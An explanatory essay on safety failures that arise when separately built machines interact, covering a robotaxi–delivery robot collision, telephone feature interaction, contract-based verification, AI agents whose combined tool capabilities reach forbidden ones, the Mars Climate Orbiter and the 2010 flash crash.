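# Safety failures between machines from different vendors when no code is malicious

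## What is an interaction failure between machines?

An interaction failure is a breach of a safety rule caused by the joint behaviour of two or more machines, each of which worked as its maker designed it to. By the early 1990s, telephone engineers were holding workshops on one form of the problem, and sociologists and safety engineers had begun to describe a wider class of accidents that no single broken part explains. Today the machines involved include driverless cars, delivery robots, trading programs and AI agents, often made by companies that have never tested their products together.

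### A collision in West Hollywood

On 27 December 2024 a driverless taxi from the US company Waymo hit a sidewalk delivery robot from another US company, Serve Robotics, at an intersection in West Hollywood, California. *Incident 881* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the date and place. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives a fuller account. The published version omits the day, the street and the robot's maker, but it is fairly safe to infer that it describes the same crash because the month, the city and the course of events agree.

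By Waymo's account, the taxi was heading east at 6:59 p.m. with a green light and its right turn signal on. The robot was already on the crosswalk, facing a steady red hand. It stopped in the leftmost lane, and the taxi began its turn into the rightmost lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the taxi hit it at 4 miles per hour. Both machines were damaged, and Waymo reported no injuries.

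Two further details are less certain. Landes, in *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection*, wrote that Waymo's system had classified the robot as an "inanimate object" and that the robot was under remote human supervision at the time. Landes was relaying the news site TechCrunch, and also reported that there was no damage, which contradicts Waymo's filing. The supervision is at least credible, because Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2024, the company's annual report to US financial regulators, describes remote operators who watch the robots over video and can help them cross intersections.

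This accident was trivial, but encounters like it are becoming more common. Serve had just over 100 robots at the end of 2024 and, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, more than 2,000 a year later. If nothing else changes, twenty times as many robots will meet any other company's cars about twenty times as often.

### The terms

A machine here is a physical device or computer program that chooses at least some of its own actions while in use. Its vendor is the company that builds it and controls its design and updates. The taxi in West Hollywood was a Jaguar, but Waymo builds and updates the system that drives it, so Waymo is the vendor that matters for its driving.

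An integrator is the party that makes machines from several vendors work together in one place or process. For example, a hospital is an integrator when it brings in Moxi, a robot made by Serve's subsidiary Diligent Robotics. Moxi carries medicines and lab samples, rides elevators and uses badge readers to get through locked doors, so the hospital has to make the robot, the elevators and the doors work together, whoever built them.

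A public street has no integrator in this sense. The nearest thing in West Hollywood was the city government, which set terms for delivery robots in the City of West Hollywood's *Request for Application Personal Delivery Devices Pilot Program* (2022). The city capped the robots' speed at 10 miles per hour and their loaded weight at 220 pounds, limited them to the hours between 8 in the morning and 10 at night, and let them travel without a chaperone. City staff had recommended dropping the chaperone after a trial in which three Serve robots made 569 deliveries over 476 miles with no reported incident. The list of requirements contains nothing about traffic signals and nothing about other automated vehicles. (The pilot was due to run for twelve months from May 2022, so different terms may have applied by the night of the crash.)

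The interface is everything through which one machine affects another. It can be a stream of messages, a shared database, a shared power line, a market price or a piece of ground. Programmers usually use the word more narrowly, but the West Hollywood case is one reason to use it more broadly. Waymo mentions no message between the taxi and the robot. They were connected by a few yards of asphalt that both were about to occupy.

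A safety rule is a condition on the whole system that must hold at all times, such as "the two doors of the airlock are never open at once". Neither door can satisfy that rule alone, because whether door 1 may open depends on door 2. A specification is a vendor's statement of what a single machine must do and under which conditions.

An AI agent is a machine in the same sense, although it usually has no body. Its core is a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. The vendor adds software that lets the model plan, use tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and act step by step until a task is complete. An agent that books travel for a customer may deal with an airline's agent from a different vendor. Their interface is then the text they exchange and any bookings and prices that both can change.

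### A three-part test

A failure counts as an interaction failure if the machines together broke a safety rule for the whole system, each machine met its own specification, and nobody intended the harm.

Two of these are easy to check against the West Hollywood collision. A car and a robot collided on a crosswalk, which should not happen. Nobody appears to have suggested that either company wanted the crash. The AI Incident Database also lists it as unintentional, but a program assigned that label, so it is weak evidence on its own.

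It is much harder to settle whether each machine met its specification. Serve states that its AI models identify traffic signals and predict the paths of moving things nearby, so a robot moving against a steady red hand may have departed from its design. It could also have left the kerb when it was allowed to and been too slow to finish crossing before the signal changed, since pedestrian signals often turn to a steady hand while the traffic light alongside is still green. Waymo's account starts with the robot already on the crosswalk, so it doesn't show when the robot left the kerb. It is also unclear whether the software or the remote supervisor set the robot moving again after it stopped. If the supervisor did, a person made the decisive move in what looks like an accident between two machines.

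Waymo, for its part, reported that the taxi was driving itself within the conditions the system was designed for. That is necessary for meeting the specification but far from sufficient. If Landes is right about the "inanimate object" label, it could matter a good deal, because there is less reason to wait for an object predicted to stay still than for a pedestrian predicted to resume walking. What Waymo's software predicted from the label is not public.

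The collision is a plausible candidate for an interaction failure, but the known facts also fit an error by one vendor alone. Waymo's software may have treated the robot's stop as lasting while Serve's software or supervisor treated it as a pause. Each treatment would be sensible by itself, but together they would produce a crash. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from one side. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, but NHTSA cautions in its *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. To determine the cause, an investigator would need both companies' specifications and a joint log, which is a time-ordered record of both machines' actions. The public record contains neither.

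The same conditions distinguish interaction failures from accidents that can look very similar from outside. In March 2026, a Serve robot struck a bus shelter in Chicago (listed in the AI Incident Database under *Serve Robotics delivery robot*). The company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass. No second machine was involved, and Serve could look for the fault and repair it on its own. This was an ordinary failure of one machine, the kind that vendors' own testing is meant to catch.

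An attack differs from an interaction failure because someone intends it. If someone had broken into the robot's video link and driven the robot at the taxi, both machines might have moved exactly as they did on the night, but the remedy would have been better security. Deliberate collusion also involves intent, but two or more parties share it. Two trading firms collude if they agree to push a price down, but two trading programs that push it down only by reacting to each other's sales do not, even if the price moves identically. Classifying a failure therefore often requires knowing what the machines' makers and users wanted and what the makers had promised, as well as what the machines did.

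### The feature interaction problem

Telephone engineers faced a version of this problem decades before robots began using crosswalks. Telephone companies had added features to their basic service, such as call waiting, call forwarding and the blocking of chosen numbers. Each feature was a separate unit of function with its own specification. Engineers could show that each one worked on its own, but some misbehaved in combination. They called this problem feature interaction, and it became a research field with its own series of workshops, which began in 1992.

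Suppose, for example, that A, B and C each have a telephone. A's line has a feature that blocks outgoing calls to C, perhaps because C is a premium-rate number or because A is a child whose parents do not want the two in contact. B has independently set up call forwarding to C, because B is spending the day at C's house.

1. A dials B's number.
2. The blocking feature compares the dialled number with its list. The list contains C and not B, so the feature lets the call through.
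3. The call arrives at B's line, where the forwarding feature sends it on to C, as B asked.
4. C's telephone rings, C answers, and A is talking to C.

A's line is set to block calls to C, but B's line forwards calls to C, so A can still be connected to C by calling B. The two features together break the rule that A's line never connects to C, although each works correctly. The blocking feature checks every number that A dials, and the forwarding feature forwards every call that reaches B. Nobody meant any harm, and B may not know that A has a block. If different companies supply the two features, neither will find the problem by testing its own product alone.

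Whether the blocking feature failed depends on its specification, even though its purpose was to keep A from reaching C and A reached C. The feature met the specification if that was "refuse any call dialled to C's number", but not if it was "ensure that A's line never connects to C", which it could not have done without some knowledge of what B's line does with incoming calls. This is a weakness in the three-part test, because vendors write their own specifications, and a vendor that writes a narrow one will nearly always meet it. The test is informative only when the specification was fixed before the accident and addresses the surroundings in which the machine has to work.

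In another telephone case, there may be no single right answer. Suppose a line has both call waiting and call forwarding, and a second call comes in while the owner is talking. Call waiting would alert the owner, while call forwarding would send the caller to another number. Both responses are legitimate, and customers differ in which they would prefer. If the designers have not chosen between them, the outcome can depend on small differences in timing inside the exchange, so the same situation can end differently on different days.

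Similar failures happen outside telephone systems. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, lists feature interaction alongside regional power blackouts, the mid-air collision over Überlingen and the 1994 shooting down of US helicopters by US aircraft in Iraq. Rushby argues that engineers can verify every component and every interaction they thought of, and the system can still fail through one they overlooked. He suspects that "emergent", a word some writers use as though such failures were a special kind, is "more glitter than substance". He attributes the failures to ignorance of what people will want from the whole system, of everything each component can do, and of all the ways the components affect one another. That seems right, and it is mildly encouraging, since people can reduce ignorance. The guidance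 for doing so is still patchy. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.7 Interaction deviations*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, makes it an objective to find deviations that come from interactions, for instance where assumptions about different elements are inconsistent, but its entry under practical guidance is "To be determined."

### System accidents and safety as a property of the whole

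The best-known account of the wider idea is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve there stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the command to close had been sent. They relied on the panel and made matters worse. Perrow used the term "system accident" for several small failures combining in a way that nobody designing or running the system had foreseen. Systems are prone to such accidents when they have interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in unplanned or hard-to-see ways, and tight coupling, meaning that events follow each other too quickly and with too little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that occasional serious accidents were normal in systems with both properties because they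 result from the design, and that extra safety devices may only add more ways for parts to interact. The West Hollywood crosswalk had some of the complexity but little of the coupling, since either machine could easily have stopped and waited. An interaction failure can also happen without anything breaking, whereas Perrow's accidents usually begin with a broken part, such as the valve.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses that harsher case. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and earlier papers, Leveson separates reliability, which a single part can have, from safety, which only the whole system can have. Nobody can tell whether a nuclear plant is safe by inspecting one valve. Rushby reports a similar point from the engineers Black and Koopman, that "collision" can't be defined in terms of a car's brakes or steering alone, although the whole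 system is meant to avoid collisions. One of Leveson's standard examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew legs of that type could do, and that the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs behaved as expected and the software followed its requirements. Leveson treats preventing such losses as a problem of control, in which somebody has to work out which constraints keep the whole system safe and then enforce them on every part. Leveson built a method of hazard analysis around that task. This view is more hopeful than Perrow's, but it requires somebody with authority over the whole system, which was at least possible at NASA. On the crosswalk in West Hollywood, Waymo controlled the taxi, Serve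 controlled the robot, and neither had any say over the other's design.

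## Why can machines that are each safe break a rule together?

Not enough information about the West Hollywood crash is public to determine whether both machines met their specifications. An invented case avoids this problem because we can write out the specifications in full and check them line by line.

### An airlock with two doors

Picture a small room between a clean laboratory and a corridor, with a door at each end. The doors come from two vendors, and the safety rule is that they are never open at the same time. Each door has a controller, and both controllers follow the same specification:

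1. Every 500 milliseconds, send the other controller a truthful message giving this door's position, "open" or "closed".
2. When someone presses the button, look up the latest message from the other door.
3. If that message is "closed", open this door. Otherwise keep it shut.

Two people, one on each side, press their buttons at the same instant, 200 milliseconds after the controllers last exchanged messages.

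| Time | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Sends "closed" | Sends "closed" |
| 200 ms | Button pressed; latest message is "closed"; opens | Button pressed; latest message is "closed"; opens |
| 500 ms | Sends "open" | Sends "open" |

Both doors are now open, and neither controller receives any sign of it for 300 milliseconds. Even then, neither responds, because the specification has no instruction for a door that is already open.

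Each controller followed its specification, and every message was true when it was sent. Neither vendor would have found the fault by testing its own door, because the door stays shut when it receives "open" and opens when it receives "closed", which is all its specification requires. Nobody meant any harm, so this meets all three parts of the test for an interaction failure.

Two presses can break the rule without being simultaneous. After door 1 starts to open, the latest message at door 2 is still "closed" until door 1 sends its next one, which takes 250 milliseconds on average. The same is true in the other direction, so around every press at one door there is a window of about half a second in which a press at the other door breaks the rule. If each door gets 20 presses a day, spread at random around the clock, this will happen about once every 430 days (20 × 20 × 0.5 seconds, divided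 by the 86,400 seconds in a day, is 0.0023 times a day). A month of trials would probably miss it. Sending messages ten times as often would make the fault occur only about once every twelve years, but it would also make the fault harder to find before people come to rely on the doors.

If a vendor must guarantee that its door is never open while the other one is, and cannot rely on the other door, it has to keep its own door shut at all times. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of two machines that can each act or hold still, where the only unsafe combination is for both to act. If each machine may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither may ever act. Under the same rule, neither airlock door could ever open. A useful airlock therefore needs at least one controller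 to rely on something about the other door, and somebody has to work out what that is.

### Contracts and the composition rule

A contract, in the technical rather than legal sense, states what a machine guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. In *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport wrote it as "E implies M", where E is the assumption about the environment and M is the system's guarantee. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), they credit the idea to a 1983 paper by the computer scientist Cliff Jones and explain that the assumption is needed because no component works properly in a sufficiently hostile environment. For example, a circuit built for inputs of 0 or 1 can't produce a sensible output if one of its inputs is 1/2.

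Contracts are useful because they can be combined. The whole system is safe if every assumption a machine makes is guaranteed by another machine, and if the guarantees together imply the safety rule.

In the simplest version, only one machine relies on the other. Suppose door 2 is guaranteed to stay shut during even-numbered minutes, whatever door 1 does. Door 1's design assumes this, so door 1 opens only in even-numbered minutes and shuts before the minute ends. If their clocks agree, the doors are never open together. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a one-way rule of this kind as the simplest available and quite useful in practice, even though it does not support circular reasoning.

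But machines that work side by side often depend on each other. Suppose door 1 behaves well as long as door 2 does, and door 2 behaves well as long as door 1 does. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin point out that we cannot, in general, conclude from this that both doors behave well, and they call such reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular".

Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when guarantees that depend on each other can be combined and when they can't. One program keeps copying the number d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. Both numbers start at 0. The first program can guarantee that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second can guarantee the reverse. When the programs run together, both numbers do stay at 0. But the first program can also guarantee that c will eventually be 1 if d will eventually be 1, and the second can guarantee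 the reverse. These guarantees are just as sound as the first pair, yet neither number ever becomes 1, because each program waits for the other's number to change first.

The difference is that "always 0" can only fail at some particular instant, while "eventually 1" can fail without anything going wrong at any instant. A rule that can only fail at an instant is a safety property in the technical sense, and "the two doors are never both open" is one. For safety properties the circular argument works under an extra condition, which is that each guarantee must last at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. If the assumption has held for the first n states of the system, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The argument then goes as follows:

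1. Before anything has happened, no assumption has failed, so both guarantees hold in the first state.
2. Suppose both guarantees have held for the first n states. Each machine's assumption is the other's guarantee, so both assumptions have held for n states as well.
3. By the extra condition, both guarantees hold for n + 1 states.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers every later state.

Put less formally, the first machine to misbehave would have to do so while its own assumption still held, and its contract forbids that.

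### The missing assumption in the airlock

Door 1 opens if the latest message from door 2 is "closed". This keeps the safety rule only if door 2 is still closed at that moment and stays closed until door 1 has shut again. Neither vendor wrote down this assumption, and door 2's specification doesn't ensure it, because door 2 may open at any time after sending "closed". The message only reports door 2's past state, but the design relies on it as a guarantee that door 2 will stay closed.

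Faster messages would not remove the problem entirely. Even if messages took no time, so that each controller always had the other door's true position, two presses at the same instant would still open both doors, because both are closed at that instant. The argument about the first machine to misbehave does not apply here, since neither door opens first. In Abadi and Lamport's terms, a single step makes both guarantees false, and their circular rule works only if no step can do that.

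They met the same difficulty in a much tamer example, joining two data queues end to end. In their style of specification, they could not prove that the pair worked as one long queue, because the two separate specifications allowed both queues to change their outputs at once. Rewriting the specifications would have solved the problem, but someone combining existing specifications can't do that. They instead added the missing condition as an explicit assumption. An integrator with two finished products is in much the same position, but also has to make the assumption true.

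A shared lock does this for the airlock. The lock is a small device or program with a single token:

1. When someone presses a button, that door's controller asks the lock for the token.
2. If the token is free, the lock hands it over. If two requests arrive together, the lock picks one and the other controller waits.
3. The controller with the token opens its door, shuts it again, checks that it is shut and returns the token.

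Each door now guarantees that it is open only while its controller has the token. The lock guarantees that at most one controller has the token at any time. If both doors were open, both controllers would have the token, which is impossible. The argument is no longer circular, because each door relies on the lock rather than on the other door.

The repair works only if the sensor correctly detects when a door is shut and the lock never gives out the token while a door is open. Engineers often put a time limit on a lock so that a controller that crashes can't hold the token forever. If a door jams open and the limit runs out, the lock gives the token to the other door and the rule is broken again. Without a time limit the rule holds, but someone may be stuck in the airlock until a technician arrives. Either choice could be reasonable, but neither door vendor can make it alone, and both would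 have to change their controllers to use a lock that neither sells.

### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes the problem more abstractly, for AI agents that combine tools. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or looking up a customer's file. In an ordinary graph of capabilities, an arrow from one to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. Spera uses a hypergraph, which can also show joint dependencies, where an arrow starts from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present.

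The closure of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from that set. To compute it, one starts with the set, adds the result of every arrow whose starting capabilities are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera's central example has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and a single arrow from u1 and u2 together to f. For instance, u1 could be access to customers' bank details, u2 the ability to send email outside the company, and f the ability to send bank details outside the company.

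- Starting from u1 alone, the arrow does not apply because u2 is missing. The closure is {u1}, which is safe.
- Starting from u2 alone, the closure is {u2}, which is also safe.
- Starting from u1 and u2, the arrow applies and adds f. The closure is {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

This proves the theorem that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. The joint dependency is essential because, if every arrow started from a single capability, anything two agents could reach together would be within reach of one of them alone.

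Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that rules of the form "if A and B, then C" behave like this, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions add up to dangerous ones. The novelty that Spera claims is a precise treatment for AI agents, with methods for auditing them. (Spera works at Minerva CQ, a company in California, and a provisional patent covers the methods.)

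One of Spera's further results looks wrong. A minimal unsafe set is a group of capabilities that can reach something forbidden but becomes safe if any single member is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a group is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But the definition gives one. For a group of ten capabilities, one computes the closure of the whole group and of each of the ten smaller groups with one member missing. That takes 11 runs of an algorithm that Spera shows to be fast. The result could hold only if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists doubt that. The proof relies on a related hypergraph problem being hard, but that problem has the same kind of quick check. According to Eiter and Gottlob's *Hypergraph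 Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI*, the open question is instead how hard it is to recognise whether a list of minimal sets is complete. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), repeats the claim.

Listing every dangerous combination of tools can be impractical. If a forbidden result takes 20 steps, and each step can be done by either tool in a different pair, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe groups of tools, more than a million. It is also hard to tell whether a particular capability belongs to any minimal unsafe set. An integrator faces this kind of question when checking whether a new tool could ever contribute to a dangerous combination. Database theorists have studied what is in effect the same question, which is whether a column of a table belongs to any minimal key, a set of columns that determines all the others and from which no column can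 be dropped. Demetrovics and Thi report that Lucchesi and Osborn proved that question NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of AI agents' tool use from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). An automatic rule identified most of the dependencies, and two people checked it on a tenth of the records. Replications on two more benchmarks were planned but not yet done. The figure should be treated with some caution, and probably read as "a large minority", because the follow-up attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment.

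Whatever the exact number, it is a count of dependencies, not accidents, as Spera acknowledges. Most joint dependencies are harmless. In Spera's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, as it should. The data suggest that the structure needed for the theorem is common in agents' work, but they don't show how often it leads to a forbidden capability.

### Does safety compose?

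Spera concludes that checking components one by one and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully the components are made. One could easily go from this conclusion to the slogan "safety does not compose".

The slogan is false as a general claim, though it is right as a warning against checking parts in isolation, as the first version of the airlock shows. One can check each of the repaired airlock's three parts against its own contract without ever running them together, and the safety rule then follows from the contracts. Abadi and Lamport proved a general theorem of this kind, and Adalat and colleagues have extended the approach to programs that learn by trial and reward. They give each program a filter that blocks some of its actions, and they build the filters from a set of contracts that they certify all at once. Each program can then rely on the others'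 commitments, so one may act while another holds still, without a central controller. They proved that the shared safety rule holds during and after learning.

Contracts can also deal with the failure that Spera's theorem describes. Spera discusses contracts and argues that this is a different kind of failure, in which no component violates its guarantee. That description is accurate, but the agent with access to bank details was safe only on the assumption that nothing working alongside it could send email out of the company. The second agent can, so its presence breaks the assumption. Writing down the assumption and comparing it with what the second agent can do would have caught the problem before either agent ran.

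The model also makes the slogan look stronger than it is. In Spera's hypergraph a system never loses a capability, so adding something can leave the system as safe as before or less safe, but never safer. The lock makes the airlock safer, but the hypergraph can represent this only if someone deletes the arrow from "both doors can open" to "both doors are open". The simplification is reasonable for permissions, which tend to accumulate, but it leaves out one of the main remedies for doors, vehicles and other machines that can take turns.

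### Why separate vendors rarely manage it

Machines that are each safe are also safe together when every assumption behind their safety is written down and something ensures that it holds. Both conditions are hard to meet when the machines come from different companies.

Assumptions are easy to miss because they usually hold. The airlock worked only if nobody pressed the second button within half a second of the first, so testing one door at a time would have revealed no fault. On the crosswalk in West Hollywood, Waymo's software may have relied on a stopped robot staying stopped. If so, Serve's engineers had no obvious way of knowing.

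A vendor also has to write its contract without knowing which machines its product will meet. Abadi and Lamport note that a reusable component needs explicit assumptions because its designer doesn't know where it will be used. But the list of things that might matter on a street or in a hospital is open-ended. Incentives probably make this worse. A contract that assumes a lot and guarantees little is easy to honour and leaves the vendor free to change the product. If both vendors write contracts like that, each assumes things that the other does not guarantee.

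Someone also has to have all the contracts and compare them. Adalat and colleagues could certify theirs together because they started with a shared safety rule, a finite model of the environment, and a common reward for all the programs. Two companies that sell to the same building have none of these unless an integrator provides them, and there is little guidance for integrators. In *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to manage unsafe interactions, but neither this entry nor its entry on interaction deviations offers a method yet.

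Until recently, the effort of writing proofs would have been a further obstacle. By 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples, and they noted that formal reasoning about systems was still rare. AI is now making proofs much easier to produce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds on this with a system in which an AI agent must submit a proof with each action, showing that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A gatekeeper program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is invalid, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is hostile or mistaken.

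This is a real advance, but it leaves the harder part to people. In one example, an agent books a family's trip on a budget of €2,000. The proof that it stays within budget relies on a description of the booking tool, which gives the amount booked as the most the hotel can charge, fees included. If a hotel could add a fee afterwards, every proof would still check, but the family could overspend. Ciliberto and colleagues list the guarantee's assumptions, make someone responsible for each one, and describe writing a formal contract as a substantial task. They also develop the method for only one agent under one contract. In the airlock example, noticing that something was missing was harder than writing the proof, which takes three sentences once the lock is in place.

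### Counting the groups

The alternative to contracts is to check the machines in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With n machines there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Five machines give 10 pairs and 26 groups, ten give 45 and 1,013, and twenty give 190 and more than a million.

Some failures happen only with three or more machines, so checking every pair is not enough. Suppose three robots charge from a circuit that can carry 16 amps, and each draws 6. Any two draw 12 amps, which the circuit can carry, but all three draw 18 and trip the breaker.

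A group of real machines can be safe while a smaller group within it is not, so checking only the full group isn't always enough. In Spera's model, by contrast, every part of a safe set of capabilities is itself safe. The two doors and the lock are safe together, but the two doors without the lock are not, so an integrator also has to check what happens when each machine is switched off or out of order. On a public street, the group changes from minute to minute and nobody chooses its members.

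Contracts avoid most of this work. Ten machines need ten checks, one for each machine against its own contract, plus a comparison of the assumptions with the guarantees. That comparison can be difficult, but it does not require 1,013 separate trials. Testing without contracts would take more than 1,013 trials if the machines run different software versions, since each combination of versions is a new system to check.

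## By what mechanisms do separately built machines fail together?

Since nobody can test every group of machines, it helps to know what kinds of trouble to look for. Separately built machines can fail together in at least four ways. They can interpret the same data differently, drive each other further and further in one direction, each wait for the other to go first, or keep undoing each other's work. (They can also all react to one signal at the same moment, or take steps that are each permitted but together exceed a shared limit.)

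### Mismatched meaning: the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather and relay signals from the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive a few months later. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project and navigated the spacecraft. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

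The orbiter used spinning flywheels to keep itself pointed the right way. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made momentum build up in the wheels, and small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know the size of every push. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how they got it wrong:

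1. After each firing, the spacecraft sent data about it to Earth.
2. A program on the ground calculated the strength of the push and wrote it to a file in pound-seconds, a unit of force multiplied by time.
3. JPL's navigation software read the same number as newton-seconds, the metric unit that the project's written interface specification required.
4. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons. A push of 10 pound-seconds is therefore 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software counted it as 10.
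5. Over several months the small errors added up, and the estimated course drifted away from the true one.

Neither program had any way to notice, because a bare number looks the same in either unit.

The navigators planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its first closest approach. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to as little as 110. The engineers thought the spacecraft could survive as low as 80 kilometres. On 23 September 1999 its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than expected and never came back. Six days later they found the mismatch in the units, and the corrected figures put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

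The mission team had several chances to catch the error. Formatting faults made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight, but within about a week of starting to use them the navigators could see that the pushes looked too small. They couldn't easily tell by how much, because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, partly because engineers had dropped a plan to turn the spacecraft over once a day and hadn't told them. The orbiter's own computer was calculating the pushes correctly, in metric units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn that these figures existed until long after launch.

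This was not strictly an interaction failure under the three-part test, because the ground program did not follow the interface specification. The case still illustrates the mechanism well, because if the specification had left out the unit, both programs would have met it and NASA would have lost the spacecraft in the same way.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is also a warning that a contract offers little protection unless someone checks that it is met. The project had an integrator and had the crucial assumption in writing, which is more than most pairs of vendors manage, but nobody made sure that the assumption held. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to verification that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. NASA had taken much the same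 view within days of the loss. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* attributed it to the agency's failure to detect the error, not to the error itself. That seems right, since people will always make mistakes of this size.

Units are about the easiest kind of meaning to check, because a file can carry the unit next to each number and the receiving program can reject a wrong one. It is much harder to check how a taxi interprets a stationary delivery robot, because there is no file to inspect.

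### Feedback: the $23.7 million book about flies

In feedback, each machine's output is the other's input, and every trip around the loop makes the effect larger. The biologist Michael Eisen came across an unusually clean example in the spring of 2011, when a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. As Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million by the next day, so he kept watching and worked out the pattern:

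1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook.
2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

One full round therefore multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, an increase of 26.84%. If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath moves to $99.83 and bordeebook to $126.84. After ten rounds bordeebook is at $1,078, after twenty at about $11,600, and after forty at about $1.35 million. The number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

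ln(236,986.56) / ln(1.268429) = 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52.

At one round a day, that is about seven and a half weeks. Nobody recorded the actual starting prices, but a starting price of $50 would add only three days. The later part of the climb fits Eisen's factors very closely. On his second day of watching, he saw the more expensive copy listed at $3,536,675.57, and exactly eight more rounds at those factors bring it to the peak.

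The spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

Eisen thought that each rule made sense by itself. Profnath probably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook, he guessed, did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have set one reasonable price and kept it, so such a test would have shown nothing wrong. When the two programs respond to each other, prices sink if the product of their factors is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. Given profnath's factor, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% was enough to make prices grow.

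This comes close to a pure case of the mechanism, though it would be a stretch to call it a safety failure. As far as anyone knows, nobody paid the price, and neither seller seems to have written into its software the rule that the programs broke, that a book should cost something a reader might pay. The remedy would have been easy. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254. Either seller could have set such a limit without consulting the other.

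### Feedback with money at stake: 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered within four minutes, and Apple briefly traded for almost $100,000 a share. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news explained these price moves.

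Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their staffs' findings that September, and CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists them. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically in Chicago. In outline (all times are Eastern):

1. Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. a program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts for a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed. Its instructions were to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.
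2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, took up some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market.
3. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs traded with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
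4. In those seconds prices fell by another 1.7%. Orders to buy futures had shrunk to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then turned, and by 2:55 the E-mini was back at its level before the crash.

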